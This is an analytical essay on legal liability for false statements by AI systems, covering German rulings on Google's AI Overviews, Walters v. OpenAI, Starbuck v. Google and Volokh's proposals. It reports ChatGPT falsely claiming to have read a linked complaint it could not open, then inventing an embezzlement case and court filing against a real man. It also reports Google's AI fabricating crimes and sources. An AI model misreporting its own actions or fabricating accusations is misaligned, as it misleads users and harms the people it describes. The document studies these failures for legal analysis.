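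The publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages over claims that those pages never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have no one to sue over a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. Baughman made nearly the same argument about American law three months earlier.

Google had warned at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible. The judges replied that Google had offered no evidence for this.

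### What the publishers lost, and the appeal

The publishers lost their request about the debt-collection company, and also their request to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by disreputable means. Neither Overview contained that statement. A reader might have inferred it, but the court could not forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves. The publishers each bear 10% of the court costs, and Google bears 80%.

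Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content (So, June 2026). Its planned appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because German procedure allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice over an interim injunction. The Federal Court could rule on the dispute only if the parties went on to full proceedings.

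### Other German rulings

The idea that a company is responsible for its automated statements predates AI Overviews. In 2024, the regional court in Kiel (LG Kiel) ruled against a business-information portal that compiled company data automatically from public registers. The portal's software had matched a notice to the wrong company, so the portal wrongly reported that a firm faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no human had been involved, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to publish through that software.

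In September 2025 LG Hamburg applied similar reasoning to a chatbot. xAI's Grok had posted on X the false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and issued an interim injunction against the company. This was an easier case than a private answer to one user because Grok posts publicly under its own account.

LG Frankfurt dealt with AI Overviews that same month, but under competition law. An association of doctors objected to a summary about a cosmetic operation and accused Google of abusing its market power. The court accepted that a false Overview could be unlawful on this ground, but refused an injunction because it did not find the summary false when read as a whole.

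Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* also cites a ruling of 12 May 2026 in which the higher regional court in Hamm based a comparable duty on unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore address the issue in that case before one like the Munich case reaches it. Vetrugno thinks all these decisions reach the same conclusion.

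The courts do not fully agree. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's application against a search engine's AI summaries and its chat-like AI mode. The company said that both features had infringed its trademarks because, when asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, they listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The court held that the operator neither steered the content of the texts nor gave the impression that they were its own commercial communication. In the court's view, the operator had only created the technical conditions for presenting what third parties had written.

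Part of the difference is legal. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the search engine was not selling perfume. The facts also differed, as SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out. The perfume texts largely matched the search results, and a link supported each statement, whereas the Munich Overviews contained invented claims. The law firm concludes that the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other, and that the risk of liability grows as an output departs further from its sources.

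The Munich and Berlin rulings are hard to reconcile on control, however. The Munich court attributed the Overviews to Google because Google alone influences the algorithms. The Berlin court found that the operator of the same kind of system does not steer what the system writes. Both are partly right, because a developer shapes how its model writes in general but doesn't choose the individual sentence. Future courts will have to decide which kind of control counts. A claimant complaining about a fairly accurate summary should expect the defendant to cite the Berlin ruling.

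### Whether outputs are protected speech in the United States

A developer that cannot attribute an output to someone else might instead defend it as speech under the First Amendment. This would subject defamation claims to constitutional limits, above all the rule that public figures must prove actual malice, but it would not make defamation lawful. Without First Amendment protection, a state could in principle hold developers strictly liable for false outputs, as English law does with publishers.

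The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of them to proceed. She said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did accept that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

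On an early motion, the judge declined to decide whether chatbot output is speech, though many writers present this as a ruling that it is not. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

Users' rights are probably the stronger basis for protection. It is hard to say what a developer means to express through an answer that none of its staff foresaw. But a person who asks a chatbot about a politician has an interest in the answer regardless of who or what wrote it, and a government that could ban the answer could control what people learn. That interest is much weaker when the answer describes a made-up crime.

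The courts in the defamation cases have so far avoided the question. In Starbuck's case, Adams applied the actual malice rule, which the Supreme Court derived from the First Amendment, without asking whether Google's outputs are speech. Neither side had a reason to raise the issue, because Google benefits from the rule and the parties had agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure.

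A developer that claims First Amendment protection for an output as its own expression makes a Section 230 defence harder. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations to a child because they were the company's own expressive activity. That reasoning would apply more strongly to sentences that a company's model writes. Relying on users' First Amendment rights avoids some of this difficulty, because the developer does not have to claim the output as its own expression.

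The Munich court also had to weigh free expression because it had classed some of the Overviews' claims as opinions. It accepted that Google could invoke that freedom despite being a foreign company. But it gave Google's interest less weight because an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express any person's conviction, and because offering the feature is mainly a commercial activity.

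## Whether a warning defeats the claim

A developer that accepts an output as its own can still argue that no sensible reader would have believed it, because the product warned of errors. OpenAI argued this in *Walters v. OpenAI*, apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory text from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. OpenAI asked for an early dismissal, which Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court refused in January 2024. Her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

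### What Riehl asked and what ChatGPT replied

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Fred Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what he did next from chat logs and his sworn testimony.

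Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then opened a new chat, gave only the complaint's web address and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet and could not read documents. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. It had little to work from except Riehl's request and the address, which contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint".

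Riehl asked whether ChatGPT could read the document and entered the address a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, who had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. Its answers described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and finance chief and accused him of spending its money on himself and manipulating bank statements. On request, it also produced the full text of a complaint against Walters by Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head, though no such case existed.

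Riehl knew that Walters had never held either post. He searched online for the accusation, found nothing, and discovered that the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it still said that the complaint appeared to be genuine. The next day he and Walters entered the same questions again, but neither could reproduce the accusation.

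Riehl had seen several warnings by then. He accepted OpenAI's terms of use when he opened a free account in January 2023, and again when he started paying on 3 May. The terms warned that output might be wrong about real people and advised users to check it. Throughout the chat, a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT's replies about the internet and its knowledge cutoff were specifically about his request. ChatGPT had also previously given him answers he called "flat-out fictional".

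The parties disagreed about how far Riehl had believed the accusation. OpenAI cited testimony that he saw at once that the summary was wrong. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) cited other passages, in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and said he had begun to suspect Walters of doing something wrong. Riehl had asked his business partner what to do. He testified that he hadn't believed ChatGPT when it said it lacked internet access, because it later made convincing statements that it had access. He also testified that he learned the truth only from Gottlieb.

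Both accounts could be right, because Riehl could have seen that the text did not describe the complaint he had asked about and still wondered whether ChatGPT had found a different case against his friend. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had testified to roughly this, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought the output might describe a different case.

### What the court decided

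According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not shown fault, and he could recover no damages.

Under Georgia law, the test for defamatory meaning is whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not, given the warnings, the knowledge cutoff, his experience with ChatGPT and the real complaint in his possession. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her order, in which she wrote that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". She also found that Riehl himself did not believe it.

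This is the least convincing part of the ruling. People who check an accusation usually do so because they think it might be true. Quinn Emanuel notes that the reasonable-reader standard allows "time for reflection", so the court seems to have judged Riehl's belief at the end of his ninety minutes of checking. That works if nothing happens before the checking is done, but it works badly when an employer reads the same accusation and moves on to the next applicant. On summary judgment, a court must also view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, and Riehl's testimony about suspecting his friend seems like evidence for a jury to weigh.

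The ruling on fault had two parts. For negligence, Georgia compares a publisher with others in its profession, and a claimant normally needs an expert to explain what those others would have done. Walters had no expert and did not rebut the evidence of OpenAI's expert, Jules White. White reported that all the major language models could invent information, that preventing every such error was nearly impossible, and that checking answers before users saw them was not technically feasible. He also described OpenAI's work to reduce errors, including further training with human feedback. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care through its warnings and what she called "industry-leading efforts" against hallucination.

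Walters argued that releasing a product known to invent facts was negligent. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake no matter how careful it had been. She is right about the argument as he put it, since newspapers also publish knowing they will sometimes print errors.

A narrower argument might have done better. ChatGPT correctly declined the first request but, when given the same address again, responded as if it had read the page. A claimant could ask whether a reasonable developer would have prevented a model without internet access from summarising pages it couldn't open. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a New York University law clinic had proposed a similar test, urging the judge to ask whether an alternative design would have prevented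 the error. But Walters would have needed an expert for that argument too.

Goldman sees another problem with comparing OpenAI to the industry standard. As the largest company in the field, OpenAI more or less sets that standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not.

The second part of fault was actual malice, which Walters had to prove only if he was a public figure. Cason held that he was at least a limited-purpose public figure, meaning someone who has voluntarily joined a public controversy and is treated as a public figure for statements related to it. OpenAI had defined the controversy as the advocacy of gun-rights groups. Walters objected that the output concerned embezzlement at one foundation, and that no controversy about this existed until ChatGPT invented the accusation. He argued that the Enron scandal was likewise about corporate fraud, not energy,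 although Enron traded energy. Cason nevertheless cited Walters's commentary on gun rights and his large radio audience, which gave him a way to answer falsehoods.

The objection deserved more weight. Models tend to set their false stories about a person in the field that person is known for, because of the associations they learn. If an invented scandal counts as part of a real controversy whenever the two share a setting, well-known people will nearly always have to prove actual malice.

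Walters also tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. The company told every user that ChatGPT made things up, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted its answers less than anyone else on Earth did. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying it may not be true. Cason treated the warnings and the efforts to reduce errors as evidence that OpenAI had not been reckless. The gossip comparison proves only that OpenAI knew some answers would be false, but actual malice requires awareness that the particular statement was probably false. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the statement before he sued.

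On damages, Walters had testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed. Georgia law can presume harm from a false accusation of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's testimony rebutted the presumption. Walters could not get punitive damages because he had not shown actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires first. He had called such a request pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and a chatbot cannot take back a statement from an earlier chat. The damages ruling would probably have ended the case even if Walters had won on the other grounds.

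Bar and Bench reports that the claim also failed for lack of publication because Riehl did not pass the output on. That would be surprising, since publication normally requires only one reader other than the claimant. Neither Loeb & Loeb nor Goldman lists lack of publication among the grounds. OpenAI had raised a different point about publication in a footnote, citing a 2019 federal ruling that erroneous software output did not count as publication under Georgia law, but it told the judge that she need not decide the issue.

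The ruling binds only the parties because the Superior Court is a trial court. Other judges, including those in Georgia, are free to disagree with it. Goldman calls its implications "possibly persuasive" and thinks the case was too weak to teach much. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* reports that Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, said at the time that his team was reviewing the decision. There is no sign that an appeal followed, and Tedone (2026) mentions none in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, a review of the case from more than a year later.

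### General notices and specific cautions

Goldman points out that if warnings like OpenAI's were enough for every reader, hardly any lawsuit over a chatbot's false statements could succeed. But Riehl saw several kinds of warning, which gave him very different information.

The terms of use gave Riehl the least warning, because users accept them once, often without reading them, and they cover everything the product writes. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI in June 2025, quotes a version under which users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". This may help OpenAI against a user who relied on a wrong answer, because that user agreed to the terms. Walters had not agreed to any terms for Riehl's chat, so they can affect his claim only through what they led Riehl to believe.

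The line under the chat box is harder to miss, but it too applies equally to true and false answers. Riehl saw it both when ChatGPT correctly summarised the real complaint and when it invented the case against Walters. Someone who knows that one answer in twenty is wrong still has good reason to believe the next one. So the more accurate a product becomes, the less a general notice should count in its developer's favour. Tedone similarly argues that the court's assumption about readers will be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more.

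A specific caution applies to the answer at hand. ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link was the best reason Riehl had to distrust any summary of the page. If the chat had ended there, OpenAI's case on meaning would have been very strong. But ChatGPT then claimed to have read the document, and an ordinary user might well conclude that the second attempt had worked. A court that relies on such a caution should also consider whether later answers contradicted it.

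The older cases the parties argued over support this distinction. OpenAI cited a federal ruling in which phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know" stopped a statement from being defamatory, but those hedges were part of the statement itself. A 2021 New York ruling helps OpenAI more because, by its account, the publication carried a general disclaimer of accuracy. Walters answered that the disputed sentence in that case was a prediction of what an audit "should prove". He relied on *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia Court of Appeals decision about a work labelled as fiction. According to his brief, the label did not settle the matter, and the test was whether readers could reasonably take the passages in context as describing real events. If a label on the whole work doesn't protect a novelist, it is hard to see why a general notice should protect the developer of a product that people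 use to look things up.

The context of a statement includes what the product is for. Walters argued that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a research tool, and that people expect facts from such a tool. Quinn Emanuel likewise doubts that courts will generally let disclaimers defeat claims when companies market their tools as powerful and accurate research assistants. If a developer advertises accuracy and then relies on a warning, it is asking the court to assume that readers believed the warning and not the advertising.

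Most readers are also less able than Riehl was to check what an AI model tells them. He had the real complaint, knew the accused man and could phone the supposed plaintiff. A customer who reads in an AI search summary that the state has sued a solar company has none of these advantages, and the links beside the summary may make it look verified. Advising that customer to check is reasonable, but few people will search court records before choosing an installer. The Munich court took a similar view when Google argued that users could check its summaries. In Delaware, the judge hearing Robby Starbuck's case against Google declined to consider the company's disclaimers when deciding whether the claim could proceed.

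In England, the same claim might fail without a court ruling on the warning. Tedone thinks a claimant would struggle to show serious harm when the only reader did not believe the statement. That reasoning depends on what the actual reader believed, so it would not protect a developer if the reader believed the statement.

### How people respond to warnings

The ruling on meaning assumes that a warned user discounts what a chatbot writes. Research on users gives this assumption limited support. Mark Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, according to Tech Xplore's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025). They also studied how well people can tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A general notice might reduce the overestimate, but it can't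 help anyone identify which answers are false.

In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania, participants could consult ChatGPT while answering reasoning and knowledge questions. Futurism reports that more than half did, and that they tended to accept its answers even when the answers were wrong.

Doubts expressed in the answer itself work better. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seems to have come from participants relying less on the engine's wrong answers, though some still followed them.

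Developers seem to be using such warnings less, at least in medicine. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study that put 500 health questions to 2022 to 2025 versions of models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. Only about 1% of the 2025 answers included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, not counting answers that only told the user to see a doctor.

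None of these experiments tested accusations against a named person, and readers may be more careful with a claim that someone is a criminal than with a trivia answer. They may also remember the accusation and forget the notice. A June 2026 review of research concluded that warning labels may be a weak safeguard when organisations offer chatbots as advisers, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). Riehl was an experienced user who had seen every warning OpenAI offered, yet he testified that he still suspected a friend of more than ten years until Gottlieb told him otherwise.

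### Warnings as a legal duty

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, investigated three chatbot providers for failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and Scaleup, the Turkish company behind NOVA AI. All three offered binding commitments, and AGCM closed the cases without finding an infringement, as it announced on 30 April 2026 in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*.

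The DeepSeek decision, AGCM (2025), shows what the authority considers an adequate warning. DeepSeek had a notice under its chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", which appeared in English even when users wrote in Italian. The company agreed to replace it with a permanent Italian banner telling users always to verify the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. It also agreed to put a similar text on the registration page and a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek promised to translate its terms of use and to work on reducing hallucinations, although it said that nobody could eliminate them. The authority thought the new banner more effective because of its language, visibility and wording, including the word "always".

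Mistral had described the risk in its terms and help centre, but according to the law firm Advant Nctm's *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026), that was not enough because users might never see those pages. Mistral agreed to put a notice in the chat window. Advant Nctm takes the decision to mean that companies must warn users when and where the risk arises. That reading would weaken any defence that relies mainly on terms of use. NOVA AI, which gives access to several companies' chatbots, also agreed to explain that it only provides a single interface to them.

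Italy's communications regulator thought it had jurisdiction over the DeepSeek case because the service worked like a search engine and was therefore covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. The competition authority tested this comparison by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with a similar title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well. The authority concluded that DeepSeek mostly writes answers from what it learned in training and that consumer law applied.

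GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* points out that the commitments don't bind other developers. The commitments protect the chatbot's user, who can then decide how far to trust it, but they give the person it describes no correction and no right to compensation. That person may be worse off, because a developer that adds the banner can cite it as evidence that no reader would have believed the accusation. A court could avoid this result by treating a mandatory warning as a minimum standard of care rather than a complete defence.

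In its complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his sons, noyb argues that a notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" cannot remove the duty to keep personal data accurate. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli compares such a notice to announcing that one does not comply with the law.

This objection is stronger under the GDPR than in a defamation case. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so a warning can in principle change the result, whereas the GDPR's accuracy principle does not depend on readers. A developer could reply that a sentence offered as a guess is not inaccurate merely because the guess turns out to be wrong. That reply would require a caution attached to the sentence itself, but ChatGPT had presented the murders as fact.

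## Fault when no human wrote the words

Before a newspaper prints an accusation, a reporter writes it and an editor approves it, so a court can ask what each of them knew. A developer's staff, however, make their last decision about a model long before it generates a given sentence. When ChatGPT generated text calling Mark Walters an embezzler, nobody at OpenAI had considered whether this was true, because nobody knew the text existed.

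American defamation law still requires fault. For negligence, a court can compare the company's conduct with a reasonable company's, but actual malice depends on what somebody thought. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court described recklessness as publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth.

A plaintiff who accuses a company of actual malice must also trace that state of mind to particular people. Judge Adams, who is hearing Robby Starbuck's Delaware case against Google, wrote that the plaintiff has to bring it "home" to those responsible for the publication. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice standard. The newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Supreme Court did not count this as knowledge because the employees responsible for the advertisement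 had not checked the files. By the same reasoning, a developer does not know that an accusation is false merely because its training data contain the true story.

### Decisions that could count as fault

Designers decide whether a model must search before it answers a question about a named person, and whether other software checks the answer. During training, engineers choose how to score wrong answers and abstentions. Testers then look for harmful behaviour, and *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* lists false accusations of serious misconduct among the behaviours they routinely test for. Managers decide whether to release the product, and after release someone decides how to handle complaints.

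Suppose testers ask a model about 1,000 real people and it invents a crime for 20 of them. The managers know that about 2% of such answers contain a false accusation, but they can't tell whom the model will accuse next. Releasing the model anyway may be negligent if a reasonable company would have fixed the problem first. It is not actual malice, because actual malice concerns a particular statement. An employee will usually learn that a particular accusation is false only when somebody complains.

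The court in Walters rejected a negligence claim based only on the model's known tendency to make mistakes, so a claimant probably needs to identify something the developer should have done differently.

### Volokh's argument for liability after notice

In March 2023, ChatGPT generated a false answer to Eugene Volokh stating that a public figure, whom he calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The answer included an invented Reuters quotation as support, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) later argued that existing law could make developers liable for ignoring a notice or designing a product carelessly.

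He explained liability after notice in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Suppose R.R. writes to OpenAI that the quotation appears in no publication and that there is no record of a federal prosecution. An employee can confirm this with a few searches. Someone at the company then knows that the accusation is false or probably false. If the company lets ChatGPT keep repeating it, the company acts with knowledge or recklessness, and even a public figure can win.

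Volokh's remedy leaves the model unchanged. The company keeps a table of assertions that people have shown to be false, and before the user sees an answer, a second program compares it with the table and removes any match. Volokh would require only reasonable steps, so a company that takes them would not be liable for knowing defamation if the program missed a variant of a listed assertion. He argues that a company that considers blocking impossible should have to prove it, given that it can build a model that scores near the 90th percentile on a bar exam.

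Volokh compares AI developers to booksellers. A bookseller can be liable for a libel in a book it didn't write if it keeps selling the book after learning of the libel, so it doesn't matter that no employee of the developer wrote the words. He thinks a developer should be at least as liable as a bookseller, because it made the program that produced the falsehood and can act to prevent the program from repeating it.

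Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts had not settled whether someone who innocently posts a falsehood becomes liable by leaving it online after learning the truth. That question is less of an obstacle with chatbots, because they write a new answer for each user. If a chatbot repeats a falsehood to another person after the company has been notified of it, the repetition is arguably a new publication, made when the company knew about the error.

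### Careless design

Private claimants may not need to have sent a notice. In a case about a defective car, a court may ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Volokh proposes asking the same question about models in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, and he suggests precautions such as having a program check that every quotation appears in the training data. If that is impossible, the model could stop using quotation marks, which readers take to mean that the words are real.

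Volokh also suggests that the software could automatically run a follow-up query whenever an answer appears to accuse someone of misconduct. When he asked GPT-4 for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. He asked for more detail, and its reply contained an apology and a retraction. An ordinary user might have stopped after the first answer and not seen the retraction.

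This seems the most promising of his precautions because it would run on only a small share of answers. But like the answer-twice method that Kalai and colleagues tested, it would probably remove some true statements along with the false ones. Losing some true answers about people's crimes seems acceptable if it means fewer invented ones, although a journalist researching a corrupt official might disagree.

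Juries would have to judge such trade-offs, which Volokh acknowledges means asking laypeople to assess complicated technical claims, as they already do in cases about cars and medicines. A claimant would also need an expert to show that the precaution was feasible, and Walters had no expert.

Volokh also looked at whether developers had considered the risk. OpenAI's 100-page 2023 report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and plans for violence, but he found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation. He cites a California product case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury counted as evidence about the design. This argument will weaken as developers mention the risk in their documents, even if they do little to reduce it.

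### Objections to Volokh's proposal

Blocking is difficult because models seldom repeat a statement word for word. Suppose the table contains the entry "R.R. pleaded guilty to wire fraud". A simple word filter will miss "R.R. admitted swindling investors", but it will remove "R.R. never pleaded guilty to wire fraud", which R.R. would want people to read. A second language model could compare meanings, but it would still have to either block or allow "R.R. left the firm after investigators questioned his accounts", which mentions no guilty plea but does similar damage. The next answer may also contain a new accusation against R.R., such as tax evasion, that nobody has complained about.

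Volokh accepts that a filter would sometimes block too much and sometimes too little, but he argues that the main danger comes from people who look up R.R. in good faith, few of whom will try to get around a filter. This answers the worry about deliberate evasion. It is a weaker answer to accidental rewording, because the model can change the wording even when the user has done nothing unusual.

A sensible rule might depend on how much reason a notice gives the company to doubt later claims about the same person. Proof that a model invented one conviction gives no particular reason to doubt a later claim about a divorce. But if the person shows that the model has invented six crimes, the company has good reason to doubt a seventh. It could then block any accusation of crime against that person unless a reliable source supports it, instead of handling each false claim separately.

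Developers will also receive notices from people who really committed the crimes, and a company that fears lawsuits may suppress true information without checking. Volokh replies that reporters also have to look into denials, citing *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a newspaper lost after nobody there listened to tapes that might have cleared the claimant. But the Supreme Court also accepted in that case that the press need not believe a denial just because it is vehement. So a complaint without evidence probably does not establish actual malice, but one with evidence that an employee could check in ten minutes might.

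Volokh himself makes a similar distinction. He would not require a developer to investigate when a model accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it. His rule works best for invented quotations and court cases, which an employee can check just by searching for them.

In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers what may be the best argument for immunity, that an AI answer can be a useful start to research that the user verifies later. The law often protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith on incomplete evidence, and a similar privilege could cover developers. According to John Goldberg's review of Volokh's published article in the legal journal Jotwell, Volokh rejects this argument because users often won't treat an AI answer as cautiously as officials treat an unconfirmed report of abuse.

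Goldberg finds most of the analysis persuasive but worries more about too little liability than too much. He points out that a private person who doesn't know which friends or employers saw an output will struggle to prove that it caused any damage. He also expects Congress to protect AI companies if courts begin to rule against them.

Other scholars would not make liability depend on the defendant's state of mind. According to a Jotwell review of her article, Nina Brown argues that developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires, and she proposes products liability instead. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" in the title of an article listed in Grimmelmann's *AI and Defamation*. They would judge the companies behind such programs by objective standards of conduct.

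Objective standards fit the technology better than tests of state of mind, because no employee considered the statement. But the constitutional limits still apply. Strict products liability requires no fault, while the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, at least on matters of public concern. Public figures must prove actual malice in any case. Relabeling a defamation claim as products liability probably would not avoid either rule, so products liability law is more useful as a guide to what counts as negligence.

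### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Starbuck, a filmmaker, journalist and activist in Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025, after settling a similar case against Meta. He claims $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His account of events is still untested, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true.

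In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely linking him to the white nationalist Richard Spencer. When asked, Bard also produced arguments for executing him. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and the scientist Jeff Dean, and asked for a correction. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day.

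Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, on 8 February 2024. Two weeks later Starbuck complained on X again, this time also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director in Google's AI divisions. Krawczyk then began following Starbuck's account. On 24 February Sonnenberg wrote to Starbuck that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned the day before.

His complaint gives few dates for the next 17 months. He then sent letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received. Neither side showed Judge Adams copies, so the judge did not know which statements the letters identified.

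Starbuck sued over 22 outputs, all produced after the second letter. The first five appeared on 14 August and the last on 17 October. Nine of the 22 concerned sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor, and four placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Others said that an ex-wife, who does not exist, had accused him of abuse, and that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order. The last output stated that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI also made up sources for its claims.

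Google does not argue that any of this is true. Its spokesperson José Castañeda said on the day of the lawsuit that the issues mostly involved Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, but that explanation does not fit the dates of the 22 outputs.

The variety of the false claims creates a problem for Starbuck, however. A letter from July 2025 could have warned Google about the shooting claim only if an earlier output had included it. If the claim first appeared in October, he would have to argue that repeated warnings about invented crimes gave Google reason to doubt every new accusation.

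### The Delaware ruling

Adams denied Google's motion on 24 July 2026. In Delaware, a claim survives this stage if it is reasonably conceivable that the claimant could recover damages. Success only has to be possible, whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) calls Delaware's rules unusually permissive. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the motion could not succeed on that ground.

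**Publication.** Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who read the outputs. He named his children and colleagues as readers and described two people who had approached him. One was a woman whose mothers' group had found a false biography of him while discussing whether to support his business causes. An answer from Google's AI had led the other to believe that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name them yet. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that someone would eventually have to identify and question them.

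Starbuck also relied on an output from Google's AI stating that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot he called a habitual liar. Adams replied that it was possible the chatbot tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had answered without manipulation by Starbuck. She inferred that some of the people counted could have received the 22 outputs.

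That inference is generous even if the number is right, because it covers false statements about Starbuck in general, not these 22. Starbuck or his helpers may have prompted the 22 themselves by asking about him. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck might find it hard to prove who else read them.

Google argued that its disclaimers kept any reasonable reader from relying on the outputs and counted against a finding of actual malice. It asked Judge Adams to accept the disclaimers' contents without formal evidence. She refused because she could not tell which disclaimer each reader had seen or how prominent it was.

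Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams distinguished it mainly because the Georgia judge had ruled later in the case, on a full record of evidence that Adams did not yet have. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. On fault, Starbuck alleges more than the general knowledge of errors that Walters relied on. He alleges that Google knew about false statements about him before the 22 outputs appeared, and that it engineered its AI to harm him.

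**Actual malice.** Adams said Starbuck could win if the letters identified the same accusations and reached people who could stop them, and those people did nothing while the AI repeated the accusations to other users. Google objected that the letters went to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for outputs. The judge answered that little case law addresses who is responsible for what an AI system publishes, and that managing such a system is a team effort, so the legal department might include the right people.

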